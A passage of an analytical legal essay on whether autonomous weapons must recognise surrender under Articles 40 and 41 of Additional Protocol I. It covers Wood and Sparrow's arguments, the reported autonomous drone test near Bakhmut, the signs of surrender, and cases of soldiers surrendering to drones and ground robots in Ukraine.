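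Wood doesn't defend deliberately making weapons unable to recognize surrender or incapacitation either. He writes in a footnote that a system's limitations are neither a justification nor an excuse, and only determine where commanders may use it. In another footnote, he says that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognize people who are out of the fight, or else commanders must use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as for a single strike after which the weapon can't attack the people it has wounded. He accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would violate the ban on denial of quarter.

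Wood's main example is hard to reconcile with these limits. An attacker wants to destroy a command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians also work. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms would kill every soldier but only three to five civilians, mistaking their mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the law would normally require the attacker to use the drone. But soldiers who hear the drone moving through the building have time to put their hands up, which they would not have with a bomb. If the drone still kills all of them, it seems to be the sort of weapon his footnote rules out. Wood designed the example to compare harm to civilians, and he could repair it by adding a surrender check, but the drone would then have to recognize surrender indoors when it already mistakes some civilians for gunmen.

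Wood might answer that the attacker's target is the command centre, so the attacker doesn't make any individual soldier "the object of attack" with either weapon. He makes this argument about the civilians the drone kills by mistake. But if it also applied to surrender, a commander could name a trench as the target, send in a drone that shoots each person in it, and never count as attacking anyone who had surrendered. Article 41 would then place almost no limit on autonomous weapons, and Wood would have no reason to want them to recognize people who are out of the fight.

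The second reading therefore seems better, provided it requires only what is feasible. It wouldn't outlaw artillery, since gunners often have no practical way to watch for surrender and still do their job. It also wouldn't forbid aiming a munition that can't recognize surrender at a machine gun that is firing. It would count against sending a drone that can't recognize surrender to hunt soldiers one by one through a trench if a drone with that ability were available. If no such drone existed, the commander would have to consider using infantry, using a remotely piloted drone or not attacking. The two sides would still disagree about how much risk to their own troops commanders must accept in that situation.

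Even on this reading, a commander who chose an unsuitable weapon might not face punishment. Umbrello and Wood note that under Additional Protocol I, attacking a person who is out of the fight is a war crime only if the attacker knows of that person's status. A commander who launched a drone that can't recognize surrender an hour earlier may have known that it would probably kill someone who had surrendered, without knowing of any particular person who had. The attack could then violate Article 41 without being a war crime under the Protocol. Wood's approach therefore depends heavily on armies being willing to hold back weapons that can't recognize when a person is out of the fight.

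Militaries have sometimes held back autonomous weapons that they thought were too likely to hit the wrong target. After the Gulf War, the United States developed a small munition called LOCAAS to find and destroy mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles by itself. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), it passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights. However, LOCAAS was designed to find vehicles, not to recognize people surrendering, and an army that is losing soldiers every day may find it much harder to hold back a working weapon.

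## The case that it depends on how long the weapon acts alone

The leaders who held back LOCAAS worried most about large search areas and long flights. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued that surrender is another reason to worry about both. His argument concerned ethics rather than law. He granted that some weapons will distinguish military targets from civilian ones very accurately, and asked whether anyone may use such a weapon if it can't reliably recognize when its targets have surrendered. His answer depended on how much the weapon does alone between its release and its strike.

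### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" when it travels very fast or only a short distance, and chooses from a few targets that someone is already watching at launch. The person who launches it can check that none of them is surrendering, so the weapon doesn't have to.

In Sparrow's example, a submarine crew fires a sonar-guided torpedo at a distant enemy warship. An American Mark 48 torpedo can run for as long as forty minutes at its maximum range. If the warship signals surrender during that time, the torpedo sinks it anyway. Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a war crime, so long as the ship was a lawful target at launch and had given no sign that it wanted to surrender, or perhaps that it was about to. We might wish the crew could abort the run, but he sees no ethical problem in the torpedo's inability to recognize surrender. Article 57 would require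 the crew to steer the torpedo away if they saw the signal and still could.

A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time, or has wide freedom to choose its targets. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed undersea vehicle with orders to attack all military shipping across a wide area. It may attack ships that were far away when its operators released it. Nobody has checked whether those ships are surrendering, and the person who authorized the mission has little idea whether any of them are.

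A weapon can act alone for a long time without a high risk of attacking someone who has surrendered. Suppose the undersea vehicle hunted only submerged submarines. A submarine can surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag, which would take it out of the vehicle's target profile. Sparrow points to an American mine called CAPTOR, which released a torpedo at enemy submarines underwater. The mine couldn't recognize surrender, but it was very unlikely to hit a submarine that had surrendered, even if it lay in wait for a long time.

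For other targets, the person launching the weapon would have to estimate the risk. Sparrow describes a calculation that combines how often the weapon fails to recognize surrender with how likely it is to meet a target that has surrendered. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every hundred soldiers a drone finds has surrendered, that each drone finds one soldier, and that the drones don't check for surrender. A single launch then has a 1 percent chance of killing someone who has surrendered, which a commander might accept. A thousand launches would kill about ten such people, or about one if the drones recognized nine surrenders out of ten. Limiting the risk of each launch therefore does little to limit the total number of these deaths unless someone also keeps track of the number of launches.

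The risk also grows with time, though Sparrow expects it to grow less than proportionally because captors will eventually take surrendered troops away. That is reasonable when infantry are nearby. But if the only enemy presence over a trench is a series of drones, nobody collects the soldiers who have surrendered, and they may remain within the drones' reach for hours.

The forty minutes in the torpedo example also don't apply to soldiers on foot. Warships seldom surrender, and a crew may not know that a torpedo is coming. A soldier who hears a drone overhead may drop the rifle within seconds, and may do so because of the drone. Twenty seconds could be a long time for a weapon to approach that soldier with nobody watching. A sensible limit would depend on how quickly the target might surrender, so one that suits ships would be far too long for infantry.

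People who disagree about autonomous weapons often agree that it matters how long and over how large an area a weapon acts alone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* warns that a weapon without limits on time and area could put large areas at grave risk. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the duration, geographic scope and scale of use of the weapons it would still allow, but its proposed ban on targeting people would apply regardless of those limits. Sparrow's argument does not rule out a drone that an operator releases at a soldier who is firing a few hundred metres away, because the operator has just seen that the soldier isn't surrendering.

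### Nobody has looked at this target

Someone might reply that letting a weapon act alone for longer changes only the size of the risk. On this view, the person who launches the weapon is responsible for what it does regardless of how long it acts alone, and may launch it if the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough. One of Sparrow's two objections is that estimating that chance before launch may not count as taking reasonable precautions, because no human has assessed whether the particular target has surrendered and the weapon can't reliably do it either.

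This objection depends on why the attacker must take precautions. A careful estimate could be enough if the aim is to limit the total number of wrongful deaths, but if the attacker owes precautions to the particular person who may die, an estimate about soldiers in general doesn't show that anyone took care over that person. Lieblich's argument about discretion also favors the second view. Sparrow thinks it is arguable that the duty is owed to the individual but leaves the question open.

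This argument can't require an individual assessment before every attack, because that would rule out most artillery fire. It is more persuasive when a person could have looked at the target. A drone that hunts soldiers one by one already points a camera at each of them, and its user has either chosen not to have a person watch the video or accepted that the link will be down. Gunners shelling a wood several miles away usually have no such video.

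Sparrow also points out that if the machine is a weapon, and launching it means attacking every target it might strike, then a launcher who gives it more possible targets is more likely to be attacking someone who has surrendered. The launcher could avoid this conclusion by treating the machine as a platform, like a crewed aircraft, that carries out its own attacks. But a machine can't bear moral responsibility, so there might then be nobody to blame. Critics have long complained about this "responsibility gap", and Sparrow observes that people who use long-leash weapons that can't recognize surrender would need the gap to exist.

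The ICRC and Wood both trace every strike back to the human who activated the weapon. If they are right, a commander can't excuse a strike on a surrendering soldier by saying that the drone chose the target.

### Denial of quarter

Sparrow also objects that releasing such a weapon to act alone for a long time may deny quarter. Soldiers who want to surrender may have no opportunity to do so because the weapon doesn't recognize the attempt, and whoever released it knew this or should have known.

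Sparrow rejects the view, held by some, that nobody can surrender to a machine that can't take prisoners. He adds that if it were true, letting the weapon act alone for long periods would be indefensible, because the user would be sending a weapon to which nobody could ever surrender. This would outweigh any apparent benefit to the user of having a machine with no surrenders to recognize.

Article 40 prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or conducting hostilities on that basis. A commander who launches a drone usually hasn't given such an order or made such a threat, so the argument is about whether the commander is conducting hostilities on that basis.

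The ICRC warns that using a weapon that can't recognize surrender "may" violate the rule against denying quarter, depending on the circumstances. It worries that swarms and other large-scale use would strike many people who were already out of the fight, "leaving no survivors". It also cites the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, who makes a stronger claim that doesn't depend on scale: deploying autonomous weapons that can't identify and spare such people would be contrary to the prohibition.

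The ICRC's reasoning works for a swarm that saturates a small position. The first drones wound several soldiers, and the next ones strike them again when they can no longer defend themselves. The reasoning works less well for large numbers of drones spread along a front. Those drones will almost certainly kill some people who have surrendered, but most of the enemy may never encounter one. Many separate violations of Article 41 don't necessarily amount to fighting on the basis that nobody will survive.

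In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, a 2026 legal analysis, Sari raises the possibility that deployment alone could violate the rule. If drones can recognize a clear surrender and hold their fire, he sees no problem. If they can't, he asks whether using them amounts to conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. If it does, the deployment would be illegal even if the drones never attacked anyone trying to surrender, but Sari doesn't say that it does.

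His point shows how Article 40 differs from Article 41. An attacker violates Article 41 only by making an actual protected person the object of attack. Article 40 concerns how a force fights, so an officer who orders that there be no survivors violates it even if the enemy escapes before the attack. If sending a certain type of drone is comparable to giving that order, a court wouldn't need proof that the drone killed a surrendering soldier.

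Wood's concession is narrower, since it covers only a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier. Few real weapons are, and a drone with a small battery will miss many people. But quarter means sparing people who surrender, so if a drone kills everyone it finds, the soldiers it misses have not been given quarter. They survive by luck, and surrendering might have made their chances worse.

Much therefore depends on whether the rule forbids only intentionally denying people the opportunity to surrender, or also denying it as a foreseeable result. Sparrow asks whether combatants must safeguard that opportunity or merely not deny it intentionally. A commander who releases a drone that can't recognize surrender may sincerely wish that it could, while foreseeing that it may attack people who are trying to surrender.

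The text partly supports the reading that requires intention. People give orders and make threats on purpose, and the word "basis" suggests a plan or policy. The statute of the International Criminal Court likewise makes it a war crime to declare that no quarter will be given, which is a deliberate act. A rule against every attack that foreseeably leaves no survivors would also forbid attacks that armies have long treated as lawful, such as dropping a large bomb on a small bunker, which will probably kill everyone inside, or torpedoing a ship, which may sink with all its crew. The law also doesn't generally oblige attackers to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they fire.

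But someone can intend to deny quarter without wishing for everyone to die. The leader of a raiding party with no room for prisoners may deeply regret telling the others to take none, but has still denied quarter by deciding in advance that surrender would make no difference. A commander who sends drones to hunt soldiers through a trench, knowing that the drones will strike people with their hands up, has made much the same decision.

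A defender could answer that the raiders would see the surrender and ignore it, while the drone, like a shell, would never recognize it. The comparison with a shell is weak for a weapon that examines each person before it strikes. It is better for an attack on a position, where the important difference may be what happens afterwards. Shelling stops at some point, and the survivors can come out and surrender to infantry. Soldiers may have a similar chance after a drone has searched their trench for ten minutes ahead of an assault. They have no such chance if drones replace one another over the trench day and night with nobody watching, because leaving cover with raised hands only makes them easier to find.

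On the most plausible reading of Article 40, a commander violates it by knowingly adopting a way of fighting that leaves the enemy no practical means of surrendering. The commander need not want that outcome, but must know of it; foreseeability alone isn't enough. This reading doesn't require anyone to invite surrender, and it doesn't prohibit most bombing and torpedo attacks. It would count heavily against continuous, unsupervised hunting by drones that can't recognize surrender. A single short flight by such a drone would rarely violate Article 40, though it could violate Article 41 if the drone killed someone who had surrendered.

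No court appears to have applied the rule to an autonomous weapon, so this remains an interpretation of a 1977 treaty. It does explain why the time a weapon acts alone and the number of weapons matter to the ban on denying quarter, even though the treaty mentions neither.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, described what may have been the first deliberate use of fully autonomous drones to kill soldiers. He said the test took place around the middle of 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. He was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy held in London, and New Scientist published his account on 10 June.

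Ten quadcopters took part. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, they were to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model on each drone searched a set zone for targets and attacked them. The drones had no data link, so nobody could watch their video or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and, he said, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

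The whole account comes from one man whose company makes drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test as of August 2026 and was unlikely to, since its official position is that it doesn't field such weapons. Ukraine also prohibits using AI in the last stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the London event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones, with people making the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

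Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, also finds parts of the story odd. Engineers normally test a weapon to collect data on how it performs, but here nobody could observe the drones as they worked. They could also have tested the navigation and target selection without live explosives, which would have avoided the legal risk of attacking real soldiers. These doubts are good reasons not to treat the test as established, though it may still have happened, since armies at war sometimes try things out hastily. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in late August experts still knew of no confirmed case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people. The UN and the ICRC warned at the time that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which suggests they didn't think anyone had clearly crossed it.

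If the account is true, the test shows why flight time is a poor measure of the leash. The drones flew for about ten minutes before they began searching, which is a quarter of the torpedo's longest run. But a submarine crew picks out a particular ship before firing, while nobody had picked out the soldiers the drones attacked or could check whether they were surrendering. So the drones were on a long leash for at least part of their flight. It is unclear how long they searched, though small battery-powered quadcopters usually can't stay in the air for more than an hour.

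Sari's legal analysis takes the reported facts as given. It may not have mattered much whether the drones could tell soldiers from civilians, because long stretches of the front have practically no civilians left. If the operators made sure that the zone contained none, they had drawn that distinction themselves before launch. The same method doesn't work for surrender, because any zone with enemy soldiers in it contains people who might surrender or be wounded.

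Sari applies the verification duty to the actual target, so he thinks verification was still incomplete when the operators activated the drones. The drones had to finish it by determining that each person they selected wasn't out of the fight. If they couldn't, he concludes, the attack broke the law. He states this more firmly than his point about quarter.

Unlike the ICRC, Sari writes as though a capable drone could fulfill the duty itself. A working surrender check on the drones would largely resolve his objections about verification and quarter.

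Nobody outside the project seems to know whether the drones had such a check. Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests they didn't, but it was a manufacturer's remark to journalists and may describe the software loosely. It is also unclear what most of the ten drones did, or whether they could have struck someone whom another drone had already wounded. The piloted drones that came later could be used to count bodies, but not to determine what the soldiers had been doing when they died.

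The argument that the test denied quarter is weaker than the argument about verification. Ten drones made one attack on a limited zone, and soldiers there may have been able to surrender to Ukrainian troops before or after it. The test would clearly violate the rule only under the most demanding reading, in which sending any weapon that can't recognize surrender counts as denying quarter. Kokhanovskyy's words would matter much more if they described the commander's plan. An officer who launched the drones on the understanding that everyone in the zone would die, whatever they did, would have come close to conducting hostilities on the basis that there be no survivors, which Article 40 forbids.

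Investigators would struggle to prove any of this. According to Small Wars Journal, drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Wreckage can provide some evidence. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, along with wreckage from other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Similar evidence from near Bakhmut probably wouldn't show whether the soldiers had raised their hands, though the drones' software, if anyone could examine it, might show whether doing so would have affected the attack.

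## What counts as a sign of surrender, and how people surrender to machines

If the drones near Bakhmut had carried software to check for surrender, its designers would have had to decide what it should look for, with little help from the law. Article 41 requires a clear expression of an intention to surrender but doesn't specify a gesture. Buchan surveyed military manuals and found that most forbid attacks on people who have surrendered but don't explain how a soldier on land surrenders. Few disputed cases have forced states to be more precise.

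### What the person surrendering has to do

Buchan derived a three-part test for surrender from treaties and state practice. The person must perform a positive act that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight. The circumstances must make it reasonable to expect the opposing force to discern the offer. The person must also submit unconditionally to the captor's authority.

The test requires a positive act, so losing badly doesn't count as surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating near the Kuwaiti border. The US Department of Defense told critics that a retreating force is still dangerous. It cited the 1950 retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, during which American and British troops, outnumbered four to one, defeated two Chinese armies. Buchan finds nothing in the treaties or manuals that treats retreat as surrender. An autonomous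 weapon therefore doesn't have to infer from a soldier's hopeless position that he probably wants to surrender.

In the same war, American tanks with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. The Department argued in its report that a surrender has to come when the other side can receive it and act on it, and that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes a risk. Buchan accepts that someone attacking fast and at night may be unable to see an offer of surrender. But he thinks a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to check with night-vision goggles or good binoculars, if they are at hand and using them wouldn't compromise the mission. For a drone that can hover, the equivalent check might be a second look from another angle.

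Unconditional submission mostly means obeying instructions. States tend to treat a refusal to kneel, lie down or stand still as a hostile act, which ends the protection that surrender gives. During the Falklands War of 1982, the head of the British Army's legal services said British troops still under fire from other Argentines could stay where they were and demand that those surrendering come forward. Buchan adds that the demands must be reasonable, so a captor can't order people to walk through crossfire and then shoot them for refusing.

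Under this last part of the test, surrender looks more like an exchange that may go on for some time than a single gesture. If the weapon gives no instructions, the soldier in the trench has none to obey. He should still be protected, because Article 41 requires only a clear expression of intention, and Buchan himself writes that expressing it creates a presumption of protection that later behaviour can rebut. But the weapon would have to judge that behaviour without having told him what to do.

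### Hands, rifles and white flags

According to the ICRC's official commentary on Article 41, which Buchan quotes, a soldier usually surrenders by laying down their weapons and raising their hands. They can also surrender by ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of a shelter with their hands raised. A soldier surprised by the enemy can surrender by raising their arms, even while carrying weapons.

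That allowance complicates Wood's argument that a machine can look for gestures that disarm the person making them. A soldier with both arms up and a rifle hanging from a strap could probably start shooting again quickly. A recognition system that required the rifle to be on the ground would miss the surrender.

The European Court of Human Rights also treated raised hands as more important than laying down weapons. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) describe the Court's 2008 judgment in Korbely v. Hungary in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre on security policy. During the Hungarian uprising of October 1956, officers aimed submachine guns at a group of insurgents, one of whom said they were unarmed. A disarmed policeman then said that the group's leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a gun. After a heated quarrel, Kaszás drew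 a pistol from his coat, and the officers' side shot him. Nobody knows what he intended to do with the pistol. The Court wasn't convinced that he had laid down his arms. It held that, to surrender, a fighter has to lay down arms and raise their hands or, at the very least, raise their hands.

Much of the important information in that encounter was spoken. The pistol was out of sight until Kaszás drew it, and the officers learned about it because somebody told them. A drone with a camera but no microphone would have recorded some men arguing and missed what the officers were told about the pistol.

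Military manuals from the United States, France, Belgium, Cameroon, Benin and Chad all accept that a soldier can surrender by laying down weapons and raising their hands. This is good evidence that official doctrine is similar across three continents, but much weaker evidence of how frightened soldiers surrender in practice, or whether that varies by country. Someone who trained a recognition system only on the textbook pose would be guessing that people under fire reproduce it.

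Military manuals disagree about whether a white flag means surrender. Cameroon's manual calls it the symbol of surrender, and the Belgian, French and Dominican manuals also accept it as a sign. In the American manual it signals only a desire to negotiate, and the Canadian and Ivorian manuals say it doesn't necessarily mean surrender. The British manual says the flag's only legal meaning is a wish to communicate, but adds that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or a small party display it during a fight. The split doesn't follow language or region, since France and Cameroon are on one side and Côte d'Ivoire is on the other.

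The ICRC uses this disagreement as an example of why a target profile can't list every sign of protection. But a machine that held fire on the person with the flag would rarely be wrong in law, whichever manual its designers preferred, because the Hague Regulations of 1907 also protect an envoy who crosses the battlefield to negotiate. If the flag is only a request to talk, it doesn't guarantee safety, since the opposing side can refuse.

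It is harder to tell whom the flag covers. At Goose Green in the Falklands, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. The incident is disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another, which may not have known about the flag, wasn't. A drone would have spared people who were still fighting if it treated the flag as covering the whole position, and might have shot people who were surrendering if it counted only the person holding the flag. The British manual's distinction seems the best default: a flag held by one soldier or a small party signals the surrender of those people only, and everyone else must be assessed separately.

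### Tanks, ships, submarines and aircraft

People inside vehicles can't always show their hands. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a tank commander might turn the main gun away from the capturing troops and have the crew climb out. A ship's crew surrenders as a unit, traditionally by lowering the flag. Sparrow pointed out that a submarine can surface and fly a white flag.

Signs of surrender are least settled for aircraft. The ICRC's commentary describes a crew waggling the wings while opening the cockpit, which would be hard to do in a modern fast jet. Jasutis and colleagues find no universally accepted standard and recommend doing everything that might help, such as announcing the surrender by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear. Even then, a pilot who stays in the aircraft hasn't laid down arms in any ordinary sense. Parachuting out is a clearer sign, but it means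 losing the aircraft.

Some of these signals may be easier for a machine to detect than a raised arm, because a turret or a set of landing gear is large and has few positions. But a turret that swings away might be aiming at something else. Vehicles can also require fewer judgements than individual soldiers. Everyone aboard a ship normally surrenders together, so the weapon has to judge correctly only once, while it may have to do so ten times for ten soldiers in a trench.

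### Surrendering to a camera

Soldiers have been surrendering to uncrewed aircraft for at least 35 years. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri used small Pioneer drones to find targets for its guns. As one flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to inspect the damage, several Iraqi soldiers signalled to it that they wanted to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues, who describe the episode, don't specify the signal. People operated the drone remotely and interpreted what the soldiers did. Coalition troops later landed on the island and took the soldiers prisoner.

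Ukraine turned this kind of improvisation into a procedure. Its "I Want to Live" project, which began in 2022, invites Russian soldiers to contact a hotline or chatbot and arrange a surrender. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by the American military law teachers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, describes the steps in the project's instructional video. The soldier goes to an agreed place and waits for a quadcopter. When it appears, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it slowly in one direction, and he follows until he meets Ukrainian soldiers. According to Jasutis and colleagues, if he loses the drone, he has to wait for another and follow it.

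The procedure removes most of the ambiguity before the drone takes off. The operator knows that somebody is coming, where and roughly when, so the raised hands only confirm the surrender. The project is therefore weak evidence about whether a drone, with or without an operator, could recognize a surrender that hadn't been arranged. It is also unclear how often anyone used the drones in the early months. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries by February 2023, and a project spokesperson reported more than 4,000 requests to surrender. But when Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte wrote, they could cite only one surrender to a drone that the ministry had confirmed on video.

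Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier surrendered without any such arrangement. In drone footage that news organizations published widely, he pleads with gestures from a trench while a Ukrainian drone hovers above him. The operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender. He followed it to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took him prisoner. His gestures weren't taken from any manual, but the operators didn't have to be certain what he meant because they could ask him and watch what he did next.

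In a similar case in the forests of the Kharkiv region, a Ukrainian brigade tracked a group of Russian soldiers by drone for several hours. According to United24 Media, the soldiers dropped their weapons and signalled to the drone's camera, and the drone then guided them to Ukrainian lines with a light. Following a light requires no shared language, and the soldiers who surrendered to the brigade over those two days included a Kenyan.

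### Surrendering to ground robots

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots, which it called the first such surrender in history (Kyiv Independent, *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones*, 2025). Flying drones and explosive ground robots had attacked a fortified position in the Kharkiv region. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside announced that they were surrendering, according to Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*.

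The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account of what is apparently the same event. It reports that a robot broadcast the message "Surrender or die" and seventeen soldiers came out with their hands up. In both accounts, a flying drone then led the surrendering soldiers to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. The brigade's claim to have used no infantry therefore applies only to the assault, since people were still needed to take custody of the prisoners.

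A broadcast demand to surrender makes the response far easier to interpret, because someone who comes out with raised hands seconds after hearing it is almost certainly answering it. The laws of war don't generally require an attacker to make such a demand. Buchan notes that human rights law might require one in a civil war where the state already controls the situation, although courts have been inconsistent about when that law applies. An autonomous robot could play a recorded demand, but if it couldn't recognize the response, the recording would make it more dangerous by drawing people out of cover and into its line of fire.

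In late January 2026, an armed ground robot called the Droid TW-7.62 forced three Russian soldiers to surrender near Lyman. United24 Media presents this as one of several cases in which operators kept surrendering troops in view and directed them until ground forces could take over. In an article on the capture, United24 Media reports the manufacturer's claim that the robot can detect, acquire and track targets autonomously while a person supervises it remotely. Those functions can find a soldier and keep a gun pointed at him, but judging whether he is surrendering is a separate task, and there is no sign that anyone left it to the software.

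Some soldiers don't know that they are surrendering to a machine. Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) describes a capture near Huliaipole in which Russians gave up after coming under machine-gun fire from a robot. Ukrainian soldiers moving behind it kept the Russians covered and took them away. The episode suggests that a special signal for machines, such as a coloured panel or a radio beacon, may not solve the recognition problem, because soldiers who think a person is shooting at them will surrender as they would to a person.

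The robots' role is least clear in the largest recent surrender. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps captured more than 250 Russians during Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in the Donetsk region. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, reported that the Ukrainians dropped robots behind enemy lines and used "Trojan" armoured carriers packed with explosives. Operators controlled the robots remotely, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026). The corps commander said the carriers were old Soviet vehicles that his troops had converted into remote bombs to break open strongpoints (Revishvili, 2026, *Operation Vivaldi, First-hand Insights*).

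In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the corps' chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, gave a more traditional explanation for the surrenders. He said the Russians were surrounded, exhausted and starving, and that whole units came out in an organized way with their officers, in effect on their commanders' orders. Militarnyi's *3rd Army Corps Captured Over 250 Prisoners During Operation Vivaldi* (2026) also says they surrendered in groups, with drone pilots and artillerymen among them. Neither report describes a signal to a robot or identifies who accepted the surrender, so they do not show that all 250 surrendered to a robot. The corps released a video of dozens of prisoners walking through a forest, but Walsroder Zeitung notes that it cannot be independently verified.

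Surrender by order would also be a problem for an autonomous weapon. If officers arrange the surrender over the radio, their soldiers may walk towards enemy lines without making any gesture that a camera could recognize, because they believe it has already been accepted. The attacking side would have to call off its drones or keep them out of the area, which it can do only if it can still communicate with them.

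Almost all of these accounts come from the side that took the prisoners, and Ukraine has good reasons to publicize them. They encourage other Russians to surrender, and each prisoner can be exchanged for a captured Ukrainian. People who died trying to surrender to a drone don't appear in the videos. The cases therefore show that people can surrender to a remotely piloted machine in several ways, but not how often it works. In each case with a clear account of the signal, a person interpreted it.

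### A captor that cannot take prisoners

In every capture with a detailed account, soldiers on the ground eventually took over from the drone. An autonomous drone operating far ahead of its own infantry has nobody to hand prisoners to, and some lawyers doubt that anyone can surrender under those conditions. A version of this argument that predates drones holds that ground troops can never effectively surrender to an aircraft, because its crew can't take them into custody. An American military lawyer gave a helicopter crew in Iraq roughly that advice in 2007. By that reasoning, a Russian soldier following a quadcopter would remain a lawful target until he reached Ukrainian soldiers.

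Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte reject this in Articles of War. They compare the drone's operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort a group of Russians back. The operator can see the Russians' raised hands, acknowledge them and lead the way. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered if they were following an infantryman. The drone doesn't need to be armed, since twenty soldiers could surrender to an unarmed medic.

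A German submarine crew also surrendered to an aircraft in August 1941. A British Hudson patrol aircraft attacked U-570 south of Iceland, and the crew showed a white flag. The Hudson could not take them aboard, so aircraft kept watch for hours until British ships could reach the submarine and take the crew prisoner.

Both the comparison and the precedent depend on people who could respond, keep watch and call for help. An autonomous drone that does none of these things has much less control over the soldier below, so he probably isn't anyone's prisoner. Once a soldier falls into the enemy's power, the Third Geneva Convention obliges the captors to feed him, shelter him and give him medical care, and they might understandably deny that a passing drone had triggered these duties. But Article 41 also covers the interval before capture. Buchan explains that it forbids attacking people who have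 surrendered but doesn't require anyone to detain them.

Under the American manual, an offer of surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it, which includes whether taking custody would be practical and safe. Jasutis and colleagues discuss an example in which the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft can't land to collect them, so on the American view they haven't effectively surrendered. Jasutis and colleagues object that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that a soldier who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender can't be attacked, whether or not it is convenient to receive him.

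They seem to have the better reading. The example persuades mainly because of the timing. With seconds to go, the second pilot would probably not notice the raised hands or be able to break off. If the pilot had instead been circling for ten minutes, watching the gunners stand beside their gun with their hands up, the aircraft would still be unable to land, but that would seem a poor reason to kill them. The American manual also forbids refusing a surrender merely because guarding or caring for the prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical, so it supports an army with drones and no guards less than it first appears to.

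Article 41's last paragraph, on releasing prisoners whom captors can't evacuate because of "unusual conditions of combat", supports the same conclusion. Jasutis and colleagues apply this principle to a platoon that has sent sixty prisoners to a building with four guards. When fighting breaks out and the commander recalls the guards, the guards have to leave the prisoners unharmed, even though the prisoners may well rejoin the enemy. They quote an air warfare manual that describes the general duty as "not necessarily to detain surrendering enemy personnel, but to desist from further attack".

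Strictly, the paragraph covers people who are already in the enemy's power, and a soldier who has just raised his hands to a passing drone may not be. But it would be perverse if a patrol had to free prisoners it was holding, while an army could kill people who had surrendered because it had sent nobody to hold them. In both cases the men may be shooting again the next day, a risk the treaty's drafters accepted. An army that routinely sends drones without infantry might also struggle to call its situation "unusual", but losing the exception wouldn't help it, because the ordinary duty to evacuate prisoners from danger would then apply.

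A person can surrender to a machine that can't take prisoners, at least in the sense that it must not attack him. It is much less clear what he should do next. If he walks towards the enemy's lines, he looks like an attacker. If he walks back towards his own, he may seem to be escaping, which would end his protection, although "escape" is an odd word when nobody is holding him. If he stays where he is, his own side may shoot him. Horbatenko told NV that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering. Jasutis and colleagues imagine forty men who lay down their weapons and approach, until half of them suddenly start to run. Those men might be rushing the position or fleeing fire from behind.

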